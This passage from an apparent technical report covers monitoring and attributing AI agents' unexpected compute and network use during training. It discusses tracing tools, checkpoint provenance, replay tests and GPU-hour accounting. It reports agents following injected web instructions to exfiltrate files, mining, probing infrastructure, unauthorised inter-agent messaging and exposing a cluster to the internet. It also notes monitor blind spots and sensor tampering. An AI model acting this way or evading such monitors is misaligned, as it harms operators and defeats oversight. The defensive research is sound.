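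Even a complete list of commands may not reveal what ran. Programmers often leave a compiled program with the default name a.out, and anyone who wants to hide a mining program can rename it. *SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that identifies programs on supercomputers by their contents. It loads a small library into each new process to record the job number, the process and parent IDs, the program's path, the other libraries the program loads and the compilers that built it.

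SIREN also calculates fuzzy hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. A fuzzy hash is made by dividing a file into pieces according to its content, fingerprinting each piece and joining the results, so similar files have similar hashes. An ordinary hash, by contrast, changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. Comparing two fuzzy hashes gives a similarity score from 0 to 100. SIREN calculates them for the whole program file, the readable text inside it, the names of its functions, and the lists of libraries, compilers and software modules.

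Twelve volunteers tested SIREN on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, between December 2024 and March 2025. It recorded 13,448 jobs and about 2.3 million processes. Most of these processes were standard system commands, which SIREN doesn't fingerprint. Only 9,042 ran programs from the users' own directories. File names were enough to label all of these programs except one, which had run 17 times in seven slightly different versions.

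The researchers compared the unknown program with the labelled ones. A copy of a program called icon scored 100 on all six measures. The next nine matches were also versions of icon, with average scores from 94.8 down to 67. In six of them, the program files scored 0 for similarity and the function names scored 82, so comparing only the files would have missed those six matches. The unknown program also loaded libraries for climate modelling, which fits what icon does.

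This identification is convincing, but it is only one case, and an easy one because an identical copy already had a label. Jakobsche and colleagues give no error rates. SIREN could presumably recognise a known mining program under a new name if the operator had a copy to compare it with. A program that an agent has just written would have no known copy to match. For Python, SIREN fingerprints the script and lists the packages it imports, which might suggest what a new script is for.

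The bigger obstacle for AI training is that SIREN doesn't collect data from processes inside containers, where agents' code often runs. It also misses programs that have all their libraries built in, because they never load SIREN's library. The container problem looks fixable by making the library's folder available inside the container, but the library would then run within the process it is supposed to monitor.

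### Matching actions to the model's output

SIREN can help identify a program but not explain why an agent ran it. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to connect programs with the agent's reasons for running them. It collects prompts and responses from the encryption library that the agent uses to communicate with its model, where the text is still readable. It also collects kernel events, such as programs starting, files opening and connections beginning.

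It then joins the streams using three clues. The first is process ancestry, which traces the process that performed an action back to the agent that launched it, directly or through other processes. The second is timing, which links the action to a model response that arrived shortly before, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. The third is matching text, such as a file name or web address that appears in both the response and the system call. Another language model checks the combined record for signs of trouble.

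In the example, the compiler's start fits all three clues. The connection at 14:10 comes ten minutes too late for the time window, and the text matches only if the address was in the original command. If it was not, ancestry is the only clue left, and it works only if AgentSight recorded the start of the background process before the shell exited.

Timing would also be less useful on a busy server. If 3,200 sandboxes each received a command every 30 seconds, about 53 commands would arrive in any half-second. AgentSight would have to separate the sandboxes by process ancestry or control group before the time window could help.

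Zheng, Yu and colleagues present three case studies. In the first, an agent assigned to build a program followed a hidden instruction on a web page and sent a system file listing user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as not fitting its task. In the second, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same mistake. In the third, six agents working on the same code sometimes delayed one another by locking files. AgentSight increased running time by only 2.9% on average. But the researchers don't report how often it links an action to the wrong response or raises a false alarm, and they staged at least the attack themselves.

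A developer training its own model may not need to intercept anything, because its training program already handles the model's text. The developer would still need kernel events to find out what a command did once it started running.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system designed mainly to trace delayed actions. The system gives each interaction with the model a numbered label, which eBPF programs attach to the resulting processes. The label passes to child processes, to any file these processes write, and to any process that later opens the file. In one test, a system service ran an agent's script long after the agent had written it. The service wasn't a descendant of the agent, but the script's label connected the service's network traffic to the interaction that had produced the script.

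This could close the gap that control groups leave when a service starts a program on an agent's behalf. But labels could spread too widely, since many harmless programs may read a file that an agent once edited. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each new prompt and keeping only a link to the old one. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread. *Agent-Warden* (2026) describes a similar system that tracks links cautiously. When a child process ends, its parent takes on the child's links to files, presumably in case the parent used what the child had read.

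### Containers and virtual machines

The type of sandbox determines how much program activity an operator can record from outside it. Because containers share the host's kernel, one eBPF monitor on the host can follow the processes in all of them. For a virtual machine, the host can measure only totals, such as processor time, memory, disk use and network traffic.

If the invented command ran in a virtual machine, the host would record about 618 seconds of processor time, plus whatever the virtual machine's kernel used, and a connection to an unknown address at 14:10. It would not record a shell, a compiler or a background process. Stronger isolation makes it harder for an agent to reach the host, but it also prevents the host from recording which programs the agent runs.

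How much this matters depends on what each virtual machine contains. If it holds one episode, all of its resource use belongs to that episode, and the operator only lacks a breakdown of what used the resources. If it holds hundreds of containers, the host can't even tell which container made a given connection.

A sensor inside the sandbox can restore the missing detail. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each agent session a new container with its own sensor and log. Each sensor followed the session's first process and all its descendants. In a test of 30 sessions, run three at a time, the sensors recorded 8,240 events and attributed none to the wrong session. This is unsurprising because processes in one container can't descend from those in another, and no two sensors shared a log. The method should also work with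 one virtual machine per session, although the test used only containers.

The method doesn't cover agents that start on a shared machine without a wrapper, agents that were already running when the sensor started, or agents built into programming tools and other desktop software. King and colleagues also assume that the sensor works properly, but an agent could tamper with it, as it could with any record kept inside its sandbox.

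An operator using virtual machines could therefore combine a sensor inside each one with the host's measurements. If the sensor recorded only the shell and the compiler, using 18 seconds of processor time, but the host measured 618 seconds, ten minutes would be unexplained. The totals would never match exactly, because the virtual machine's kernel also uses some processor time, but a gap that large would be easy to notice.

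## Linking a measurement to an episode and a checkpoint

By 14:10, the firewall has logged the invented background process's connection to an unknown address, the host has recorded the process's control group, and the training system has stored the command that started it. An investigator has to join these records to find out which episode and which version of the model were responsible. The join takes seven steps, and each step needs an identifier that appears in both sets of records being joined.

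### From the alert to the training job

Suppose the firewall's alert contains the time 14:10:07, the host's address, port 40112 and the outside destination. The host's log of translated connections shows that port 40112 belonged to the private address 10.10.0.2 at that moment, and an address log shows that sandbox 81 held that address from 13:59 until 14:30. A kernel monitor on the host also recorded the connection, along with the control group of the agent's first tool call. The training program's records assign sandbox 81 to episode 5521. The first tool call in that episode came from a response that an inference server finished just before 14:00. The server stored the text of the response with the policy version, 412, which belongs to a training run that the scheduler started as job 7.

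| Step | Identifier needed | Clock accuracy needed | If the identifier is missing or reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert to private address | Port and destination in the host's translation log | Shorter than the time before the host reuses a port | The trail stops at the host or leads to the port's next user |
| Private address to sandbox | Address, with the start and end of each assignment | Shorter than the gap between two sandboxes with the same address | An earlier or later sandbox gets the blame |
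| Sandbox to control group | Group ID in the kernel's record of the connection | None with the ID; otherwise shorter than a typical command | Investigators know the sandbox but not the command |
| Control group to episode | Sandbox ID, its purpose and the attempt number | Shorter than the gap between episodes in a reused sandbox | Several episodes remain possible |
| Episode to inference request | Session ID and step number | None, because the order of steps is enough | Investigators have to match by time |
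| Request to policy version | Version number for each token | None with the number; otherwise a few seconds around each update | Several versions remain possible |
| Policy version to training job | Run ID, version number and a fingerprint of the weights | None | Two different sets of weights share a number |

Machines on one local network can usually keep their clocks within a few milliseconds of one another, which should be enough for every step. Timestamps cause more trouble than clock differences, because a flow record may cover five seconds, and one program may stamp a request when it arrives while another stamps it when it finishes, minutes later. The transcripts that METR received from OpenAI had no timestamps for individual actions.

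Other measurements start further along the chain. An unexplained rise in a sandbox's processor time is already tied to a control group, so only four steps remain. Unexplained work on an inference server has no associated sandbox, but the server's schedule log can list the requests that were running. Dividing the GPU time between those requests is a separate problem.

A measurement is easiest to link to an episode when each episode has its own sandbox. The training system described in *Rufus-Air* (2026) gives every active episode a small virtual machine for as long as the episode lasts.

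Amazon's system needs more labels. Yan and colleagues distinguish an episode's trajectory, an attempt (one start of the agent) and the acquisition of a sandbox. If an agent crashes and starts over in a new sandbox, a log that contains only the trajectory's ID won't show which attempt made the connection. The grading sandbox also needs its own label because it runs code that the agent changed and could therefore contact an outside address after the agent has stopped.

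Training systems often record the link between an episode and its inference requests, because the training algorithm needs it too. In *Polar* (2026), the agent's requests to the model pass through a gateway, and each trace contains a session ID. The system in *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) stores the exact boundaries of every model call, even when an episode splits into branches. It uses the session and segment to join the record of actions and scores to the record of tokens. *TrajectoryDB* (2026) proposes a database organised into sessions, turns, steps and messages, where a step is one request to the model plus whatever the agent executes as a result. A step is close to the unit an investigator wants, because it connects a command to the request that produced it.

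However, a training algorithm doesn't need network addresses or control groups, so a developer would have to choose to log them. The natural time to do this is when the training program acquires the sandbox, because the session ID, sandbox ID and address are all available then. One extra log line would connect the security records to the training records.

### Matching by time alone

Without that line, an investigator may have to rely on timestamps. Suppose 2,000 episodes are running and each executes code 5% of the time. About 100 are doing so at any moment, so an alert will always coincide with some of them, even if a misconfigured server caused it.

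Repeated alerts reduce the number of candidate episodes if a single episode caused them all. An innocent episode has a 5% chance of executing code during any one alert, so of 2,000 innocent episodes, an average of 100 would match one alert, 5 would match two independent alerts, and 0.25 would match three. But ROME's alerts came from several training runs, so no single episode could have been running during all of them.

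Timing is much stronger evidence on a host with only one sandbox. There, the alert already identifies the sandbox, and the investigator only has to find out whether the agent's code or something else on the machine, such as an automatic update, made the connection. If the real cause had nothing to do with the agent, the probability that five independent alerts would all coincide with code execution is

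$$0.05^5 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about 3 in 10 million.

This figure is easy to overstate. If one command tries to connect five times, the five alerts count as one coincidence, which has a probability of 5%. The agent may also be busier than assumed, since Amazon's sandboxes were active for 9–26% of their lifetimes. At 26%, the probability of five coincidences rises to about 1 in 840.

Imprecise timestamps have a similar effect. Suppose the agent runs one 3-second command every minute, which gives the original 5%, but the timestamps could be off by up to 5 seconds in either direction. An alert would then match if it fell in a 13-second window around the command. The chance of a match rises to 22%, and the chance of five matches to about 1 in 2,100. On a cluster of 2,000 such hosts, each with a harmless source of five alerts, about one agent would be implicated by chance alone.

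A mismatch in timing also does not rule out an agent as the cause. The background process connected ten minutes after the command that started it, quite possibly while the agent was waiting for its model's next response.

If the traffic is ongoing, an operator can instead find its source by experiment. Freezing half of the sandboxes shows which half the traffic comes from, and 11 such splits can narrow 2,000 candidates to one. This interrupts training, and it is harder to do if several agents are responsible or the traffic is intermittent. But it tests the cause directly, so it gives better evidence than a match in timing.

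### Several versions in one episode

Even after finding the right inference request, an investigator may have trouble identifying the version of the model behind it, because in asynchronous training the trainer updates the weights while episodes are still running. The alternative is to wait for every episode in a batch to finish before each update. *MOLT* (2026) explains that developers avoid this because one episode may finish in seconds while another waits minutes for a tool, leaving the training GPUs idle until the slowest episode is done.

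Suppose episode 5521 starts just before 14:00 and lasts 30 minutes, and the trainer updates the weights every 5 minutes, starting at 14:03. The episode spans six updates and therefore seven versions of the weights, 412 to 418. Version 412 generated the command, but the inference servers had loaded version 414 by the time of the alert at 14:10. Anyone who looked up the version in use at that time would wrongly attribute the command to version 414.

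The right version may also no longer exist. If the trainer saves every tenth version, it keeps 410 and 420 but none of the seven versions used in the episode. On that schedule, about three in ten episodes of this length would include no saved version. A developer could reduce the problem by saving any versions still loaded when an alert arrives, but in this case version 412 might already be gone.

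The record needs more detail if a system changes the weights mid-episode. In the systems described in *Laminar* (2025) and *DORA* (2026), a single version of the weights generates the whole episode. Laminar's trainer typically moves ahead by fewer than three versions in the meantime, and DORA limits how old a version may be when training uses the episode. For both, one version number per episode is enough, provided it is the version on the inference server and not the trainer's latest.

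A single version tag per episode is less reliable when the weights change mid-episode, as they do in the system in *Li²SAO* (2026). The system in *Motif 3* also updates weights mid-episode but keeps only one tag per episode. It discards episodes more than one update old, so the tag is probably off by at most one version for the episodes it trains on. The error could be larger for discarded episodes.

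Recording a version for every token avoids the problem. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also stores each token's log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the version gave to that token. The training algorithm needs these probabilities to correct for old data, but they could also help an investigator check the version labels. If a saved checkpoint generated a passage, running the passage through it again should give nearly the same probabilities. A large difference would suggest that the checkpoint or the version label is wrong.

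Li and colleagues also separate the time an episode spends running from the time it waits to be used in training. For a single token, the number of updates between writing and training is

$$j - v = (c - v) + (j - c)$$

where $v$ is the version that wrote the token, $c$ is the trainer's version when the episode finished, and $j$ is the trainer's version when it used the episode. If episode 5521 finished at version 418 and waited until version 421, the command was nine updates old by then, six from the episode itself and three from waiting.

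The update at that point produces version 422, the first that could have been trained on the episode. Since version 421 appears at 14:43, an investigator who responded to the alert immediately would have about half an hour to remove the episode from the queue. After that, removing its influence would require going back to an earlier version.

Even if the trainer used the episode, the model may not have learned from the command. With a limit of eight updates, the system in *Li²SAO* would discard data as old as this command. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes a less wasteful method, which trains on an episode's recent tokens if there are enough of them and ignores the old ones. The command would then not affect the weights directly, but the agent's later actions would, including any that benefited from the command. The same system can also duplicate valid episodes to replace failed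 ones in a group, so a single episode could count twice. To find out whether training reinforced the command, an investigator would need a record of how the trainer treated the command's tokens, not just a list of the episodes in each batch.

### Tracing a checkpoint to the runs that produced it

Every training run may have a version 412, and a single run can have two. If a run crashes after version 412 and restarts from version 410, the trainer will produce versions 411 and 412 again, probably with different weights. Storing a short fingerprint of the weights with the version number would distinguish checkpoints that share a number.

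A developer also needs to know which checkpoints came from which. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had to shut down its research model and the models derived from it, and it found one checkpoint from the same family late. A record of each checkpoint's ancestry would make related models easier to find.

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that kept records of this kind while four Claude agents trained a small open model for 104 hours, each with a server of eight GPUs. A service outside the agents' sandboxes started their jobs and accounted for GPU time. It wrote each request in a journal before acting on it, so the request would still be on record if the server then failed. For each checkpoint, the system recorded the job that wrote it, the datasets and earlier checkpoints that went into it, the version of the code, and the evaluations that followed.

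The cloud platform took back three of the four servers during the experiment, but the researchers could still use the record to recover the ancestry of every checkpoint the agents submitted. The winning model was an average of two agents' models, and its history included training by all four agents, so no single run produced it. But if training had reinforced something unwanted in one of its ancestors, the record would at least list the runs to examine.

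The winning model descended from 108 datasets that the agents had assembled, but 30 of these were lost with the servers' local disks before the researchers could scan them for test questions. The ancestry record covers only jobs and saved checkpoints. An investigator could use it to find a reinforcement learning job, which typically lasted 1.6 hours, but not a single episode or an unsaved version of the model within that job.

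*LABFACTORY* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) recorded resource use for each episode. The episodes are far longer than most training rollouts. In each one, an AI agent has 12 or 24 hours to build a piece of scientific software, which a separate machine then tests. The system reserves a budget for each computing job and afterwards charges what the job actually used. The median episode lasted 13 hours and used 28 million tokens and 106 minutes of GPU time. The logs link each test result to the episode in which the agent built the software.

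These figures come from ten runs that Wu and colleagues selected because they succeeded, and the GPU time is a total for each episode that isn't broken down by activity. Wu and colleagues also compared some of the finished software with a plain language model. Their records give GPU use to a tenth of a minute but don't establish whether the software and the baseline used the same model.

LinkedIn uses a similar record commercially. Ray, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle*, point out that delegating experiments to agents doesn't by itself create a record of which model revision produced a result. Their system therefore logs all execution events and links each output to the experiment it came from.

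Together, the three systems are good evidence that developers can keep episode totals and checkpoint histories without stopping the work. They are weaker evidence about an agent that bypasses the services that keep the records, because the agents in these projects requested computing power through those services. A mining program that an agent started directly on its own server would leave no request in Athanor's journal.

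### Whether a version is more prone to the behaviour

A complete chain can establish that version 412 wrote the command, but not that it was more likely to write such a command than version 411 or 420. A model's output is partly random, so any version that serves enough episodes will occasionally do something rare. Neighbouring versions may also differ very little. Li and colleagues observe that even when an episode spans several updates, the newest version can still give the text already written probabilities similar to those from the versions that wrote it.

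Returning to version 411 might remove the behaviour if it began at version 412, but would not if it had been equally rare for the previous thousand versions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish whether misbehaviour emerged suddenly, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

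Ordinary training already provides some evidence, because each version of the model has taken part in many episodes and a developer can search the transcripts for the behaviour and plot its rate over time. OpenAI did this for one of the runs that contributed to its research model, and found that the model probed infrastructure outside its task more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, so a count of all such messages would not have shown the sharp rise in the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents.

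A trend over many versions is more convincing than a comparison of two, but it can still mislead. The rate could rise without any change in the model's tendencies if the tasks became harder during training or some of them broke. A developer has to keep the tasks fixed to tell whether the model itself changed.

### Replaying the task on neighbouring checkpoints

In a replay test, a developer runs the same task many times on each of two or more checkpoints and counts how often each repeats the behaviour. For episode 5521, the nearest saved checkpoints are 410 and 420. Both come before version 422, so neither was trained on the episode.

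Suppose version 420 opens an unauthorised connection in 3 of 1,000 replays and version 410 in none. The difference could easily be chance. If the two versions were equally prone to this, each of the three events would be equally likely to come from either version. All three would come from version 420 one time in eight, and all three would come from the same version, either 410 or 420, one time in four.

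The zero is also less informative than it looks. If a version has a true rate of $p$, the probability of seeing no events in $n$ independent replays is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with zero events, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Zero events in 1,000 replays rule out only rates above about 0.3%, which is the rate observed for version 420. The three events observed for version 420 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.06% and 0.9%.

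Six events from one version and none from the other would be fairly persuasive evidence that the versions differ, because two equally prone versions would produce such a one-sided result only 1 time in 32. If the true rates were 0.3% and zero, the developer would need about 2,000 replays of each version to expect six events. Rarer behaviour requires far more replays, and showing that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 with no events. That is more than twice the number of episodes in an average training run at Amazon, assuming each episode used two sandboxes.

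A developer can make rare events more common by starting the replay just before the command, which requires restoring the situation the agent was in. *Belayer* (2026), which describes a system for recovering from crashes, explains that restoring the conversation alone isn't enough, because earlier commands have changed the files and running programs in the sandbox. The system saves the conversation, files and running programs together between two actions.

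Suppose one attempt in 50 reaches the situation that preceded the command, and version 420 then opens the connection 15% of the time, which gives the original overall rate of 0.3%. If the developer starts every replay from that situation, 1,000 replays should produce about 150 events. If version 410 produced only 100, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. This shortcut misses any difference in how often the two versions reach the situation, and it makes each version continue a conversation that another version wrote.

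An even less demanding test is to give each checkpoint the recorded conversation and calculate the probability of the exact command that followed. This needs no sandbox. But an agent could open the same connection with many different commands, so a checkpoint might be unlikely to write that one and still be prone to the behaviour.

The conditions of the replay can matter more than the checkpoint. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by more than a factor of 100 with the system prompt and harness (the program that runs a model as an agent) used in its products. If the true rate were 0.3% under the original conditions and a hundredth of that in the replay, 1,000 replays would produce 0.03 events on average, so observing none would provide almost no information about the original behaviour.

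A replay with easier tasks or a smaller reasoning budget could make a checkpoint appear much safer than it was. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's internal tests. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to participate on the board.

Some conditions are hard to recreate. Belayer is designed for sandboxes that block programs from writing outside them, so its saved state wouldn't include messages on a shared server. An agent that attacked a website after reading other agents' notes might do nothing unusual in a replay without the notes. The developer may also have fixed the flaw the agent used, and shouldn't reopen a route to the internet just to repeat the test. A decoy server with a copy of the notes would be safer, though a capable model might recognise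 it as a test.

A replay usually can't repeat an episode exactly. *TrajectoryDB* lists the temperature and random seed, which control how a model samples its words, among the settings a trajectory often records for reproducibility. Restoring them helps, but a model's output can still change slightly when different requests share the GPU, which is another reason to run many replays and compare rates.

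Finally, the developer should leave the original incident out of the count. A checkpoint that attracts attention because of one bad episode will tend to look worse than it is if that episode counts against it. Athanor reports a similar effect in test scores. Zhou and colleagues' agents re-evaluated 23 of their best checkpoints, and in 19 cases the first score was higher than the average of the later ones, because the agents had picked those checkpoints partly for a lucky first result. The average difference was only 0.4 points on a 100-point scale, but a single event can matter much more when events are rare. With 3 events in 1,000 replays, adding the original would raise the total by a third.

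## Deciding which resource use is unexpected

An investigator can trace a connection back to episode 5521 only if something first marks it as suspicious, which requires an expectation of what the job should have been doing. An operator can write that expectation as a fixed rule, base it on similar jobs, or add up everything the cluster did and look for activity that remains unexplained. Totals could reveal GPU use that no rule forbids, but they would miss a message too small to affect them, which a rule can catch.

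### Fixed rules

A rule such as "this job may not contact that address" needs no history or statistics. A single violation, however small, is enough to raise an alert. The firewall that first flagged ROME's traffic applied rules of this kind.

Rules can cover computing as well as network traffic. An operator could allow only the trainer and the inference server to open a training GPU. That would catch a separate mining program as soon as it started, without measuring how much of the GPU it used. Another rule could forbid processes from running after the tool call that started them ends. That would catch the invented background process, along with some harmless ones.

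Someone has to write the rules in advance, and a permitted network route can still be used for a forbidden purpose, as OpenAI's Artifactory server was. A rule listing which package registries a mirror may contact would be stricter, but someone would have to keep the list current, because an outdated list triggers alerts about legitimate work.

### Comparison with similar jobs

Where nobody can write a rule, an operator can look for jobs that differ from others of the same kind. This is easier in reinforcement learning than in most computing, because many episodes attempt the same task. If the sandboxes for eight episodes of one task use 40, 44, 45, 47, 50, 52, 55 and 618 seconds of processor time, the last is clearly an outlier.

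A common automatic test, which flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean, would miss the 618-second episode. That episode inflates both the mean (119 seconds) and the standard deviation (202 seconds), so it is only about 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. No value in a group of eight can be further away than that. Measuring distance from the median works better. The median is 48.5 seconds and the median distance from it is 4 seconds, so the outlier is about 142 times as far from the median as a typical episode.

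The comparison fails if the unusual behaviour becomes common. If training rewarded the background process, later versions of the model would start it in most episodes, and the episodes without it would be the outliers. An operator also needs a baseline that doesn't change during training, such as an earlier checkpoint's resource use on the same tasks.

Baselines also go out of date as legitimate use changes. On the Harvard cluster, Zheng and colleagues found that people who ran coding agents made up 19.5% of users in July 2026 but accounted for 55.8% of the jobs and 42.7% of the GPU-hours. Agents issued commands at about 21 times the human rate and continued through nights and weekends. A third of agents' jobs finished within a minute, compared with 9.3% of people's jobs, and agents cancelled 10.3% of their jobs, compared with 2.3% for people. Some of the gap may arise because people who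 use agents do different work.

Much of the agents' activity would look suspicious against a baseline from before people used them. Hundreds of very short jobs at three in the morning, for example, might once have suggested a stolen account. Downloads from outside the cluster are also a poor warning sign, because 77% of the agent users had made them.

A baseline that adapts quickly has the opposite fault, because it would come to treat misuse as normal if enough agents did it. Agents at Harvard, for example, also ran computations on the shared login machines and started a server that exposed the cluster to the internet without a password. A fixed rule would keep flagging such actions however common they became.

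Expected GPU use also depends on the task. In *SINGULARITY-BENCH*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents six AI development tasks, each with its own GPUs and time limit, and plotted GPT-6.1 Sol's GPU activity on each. The model kept all four of its GPUs busy most consistently when it was pre-training a language model. In the reinforcement learning task, it used them in short bursts, with partial or no activity in between. When it had to write the software that runs a coding agent, it barely used its one GPU. A single baseline for this model would therefore be almost useless for identifying unexpected GPU use.

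These traces cover one run per task, so they don't show how much two runs of the same task differ. Another experiment suggests the difference could be large. At four reasoning-effort settings, Claude Opus 5.5 worked on the same inference task for between 3.8 and 10.9 hours, although it was told to use all 12 hours.

A useful baseline therefore has to be specific to the task, the model and its settings, but each added condition leaves fewer jobs to compare. To set a threshold that only one normal job in 1,000 would cross, an operator needs records of several thousand normal jobs, and there are no such records for a new task or model.

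### A balance for the whole cluster

The third method doesn't need to know what a typical job looks like. It starts from the total and subtracts everything the operator can explain:

$$\text{total use} = \text{explained work} + \text{idle time} + \text{overhead} + \text{unaccounted use}$$

The total here covers every GPU-hour in the period, including idle ones. Overhead is time spent on tasks such as loading weights, testing hardware and restarting failed jobs.

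The operator has to calculate the explained work from what the jobs produced. If it counted every allocated GPU-hour as explained, it would count the mining on ROME's training GPUs as part of the training job. The Samsung run described earlier processed about 12 million tokens per GPU-hour, so at that speed, processing 12 billion tokens would take 1,000 GPU-hours. If a job logged that many tokens but was allocated 1,050 GPU-hours, the other 50 would need another explanation.

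Diverted computing then ends up in the remainder whether it runs on an idle GPU, where it reduces the measured idle time, or on a busy one, where it slows the training and so reduces the explained work.

An invented day on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs could look like this:

| Item | GPU-hours | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 240,000 | None, if the operator has counted the GPUs correctly |
| Explained work | 204,000 | 2,040 (1%) |
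| Idle time | 24,000 | 480 (2%) |
| Overhead | 9,600 | 960 (10%) |
| Unaccounted use | 2,400 | About 2,300 |

The remainder is 1% of the total, or 2,400 GPU-hours, which is what 100 GPUs produce by running all day. But the remainder inherits the errors of everything subtracted to reach it. If those errors are independent, they combine as

$$\sqrt{2040^2 + 480^2 + 960^2} \approx 2300$$

so 2,400 GPU-hours is hardly more than the balance would show by chance. An error of 1% could hide 100 GPUs mining around the clock, or make an honest cluster look as if it had lost them.

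Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, defines "material unaccounted for" in its safeguards glossary as the difference between the amount the books show and the amount a physical inventory finds:

$$\text{MUF} = (\text{PB} + X - Y) - \text{PE}$$

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, $X$ is what came in, $Y$ is what went out, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. A plant that starts with 100 kg, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg should have 110 kg. If the ending inventory is 109.5 kg, half a kilogram is unaccounted for.

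The IAEA expects records to match inventories exactly for items that inspectors can count, such as sealed fuel rods. It expects some difference for powders and liquids, because measurements are imperfect. GPUs can be counted like fuel rods, so a missing GPU calls for an explanation straight away. GPU-hours are more like powders, since a missing GPU-hour may only mean that someone estimated a job's speed badly.

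A small percentage uncertainty can also matter a great deal at a large plant. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, 1% is 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA assumes is enough to make a bomb. The agency therefore backs up the accounts with seals and cameras. On a cluster, fixed rules and records of running programs could serve a similar purpose.

The parallel is limited because inspectors who doubt an inventory can weigh the material again, but they cannot remeasure GPU-hours that have already been used. The balance therefore depends entirely on records made at the time.

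Keeping the balance for longer helps if the errors are random. Over 30 days, 100 diverted GPUs would use 72,000 GPU-hours. Random daily errors of 2,300 GPU-hours would add up to only about 12,600 because many of them cancel out, so the diversion would be easy to see. If the operator overestimates the training speed by 1% every day, however, the error grows in proportion to time, as the diversion would, so a longer period doesn't help.

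Another option is to calculate the balance for a smaller unit, such as one machine, much as the IAEA divides a plant into material balance areas. A machine with eight GPUs has 192 GPU-hours a day. One hijacked GPU accounts for an eighth of them, which should be noticeable even if the estimates for that machine are off by 5%. This works well for detecting a mining program that takes over a few GPUs, but much less well for one that takes 1% of every GPU.

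### From treaties to a single company

Proposals for international agreements on AI use a similar balance, called compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes it in three steps. A data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did. Outside verifiers check the registry, for example by re-running part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. The data centre then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

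*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes this step in a larger scheme, in which verifiers would have to confirm that declared work was what the state claimed, that the rest of each known data centre's capacity was accounted for, and that no secret data centres existed. In one version, secured computers would check whether the declared work adds up to a total estimated from power meters or other physical sensors. The paper lists this estimate as an unsolved research problem because it requires knowing how efficiently a given workload could run on a given cluster.

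A treaty can work even if quite a large number of GPU-hours remain unexplained. Baker and colleagues are concerned with uses of thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for 60 days would use about 2.9 million GPU-hours. A 1% error on the 10,000-GPU cluster over the same period is 144,000 GPU-hours, or 5% of what that run would need. An operator could therefore rule out a forbidden run of this size without explaining every GPU-hour.

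That argument fails inside a company worried about its own agents. An agent might do serious harm with a few minutes on one GPU, or with none, so even the smallest realistic remainder would not rule out such harm. The violation can also happen inside a job the company declared.

In other respects the company's task is easier. It can read its own code, data and counters, and it can re-run work without having to protect a rival's secrets. Its opponent is also weaker, because an agent normally controls only a sandbox, while a state under a treaty may control every machine in the building. Scher and Thiergart note that many of their mechanisms would also suit domestic regulation of companies. Most of these advantages disappear there, because the company is again the party under suspicion.

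The gap between these two situations is especially wide for power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computing a trusted power meter would leave room for. Their balance is in energy:

$$E = r_d C_d + r_h C_h + E_0$$

Here $C_d$ and $C_h$ are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, $r_d$ and $r_h$ are the energy each operation uses, and $E_0$ is overhead. The meter measures only the total energy, $E$. On an A100 GPU, a declared operation in a common 16-bit number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. A dishonest operator could make the declared operations use less energy and run hidden operations with the energy saved.

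In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the GPU's full capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format. It is a cautious upper limit, and in an actual test the researchers hid 0.41 of a GPU's capacity. With every restriction they considered, including a re-run of the declared work and a known clock speed, the limit fell to 0.059.

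A developer checking on its agents can meet several of those conditions, because it knows its own data and can read the clock. The agents also can't choose the number format of the main training run, so the real margin may be narrower than 0.059. But the experiments covered single GPUs and don't establish a margin for a cluster. If 0.059 applied to each of 10,000 GPUs, the margin would be large enough to hide the work of 590 GPUs. A power meter is therefore better for checking the balance of work than for replacing it.

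### Recognising a workload from outside

Operators may also be able to tell what kind of program is running from its power use or hardware counters. This research began with ordinary supercomputers. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) cite a 2014 case in which researchers mined digital currency on a computer belonging to the US National Science Foundation. In experiments from 2015 to 2017, they measured the electric current of a rack of 36 machines and trained a classifier to recognise 12 scientific programs. The classifier's precision, the share of its identifications that were correct, reached 97%.

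None of the programs was disguised to avoid detection. The method also suited its setting, because 10 to 50 applications make up most of the work at many such centres, and an operator could learn to recognise them all. It suits AI agents less well because they keep writing new programs.

A 2019 study by Gangwal and colleagues, *Detecting Covert Cryptomining Using HPC*, looked for mining directly. HPC here means hardware performance counters, which count low-level events inside a processor, rather than high-performance computing. Gangwal and colleagues predicted that miners might escape detection by limiting their activity and giving up some profit.

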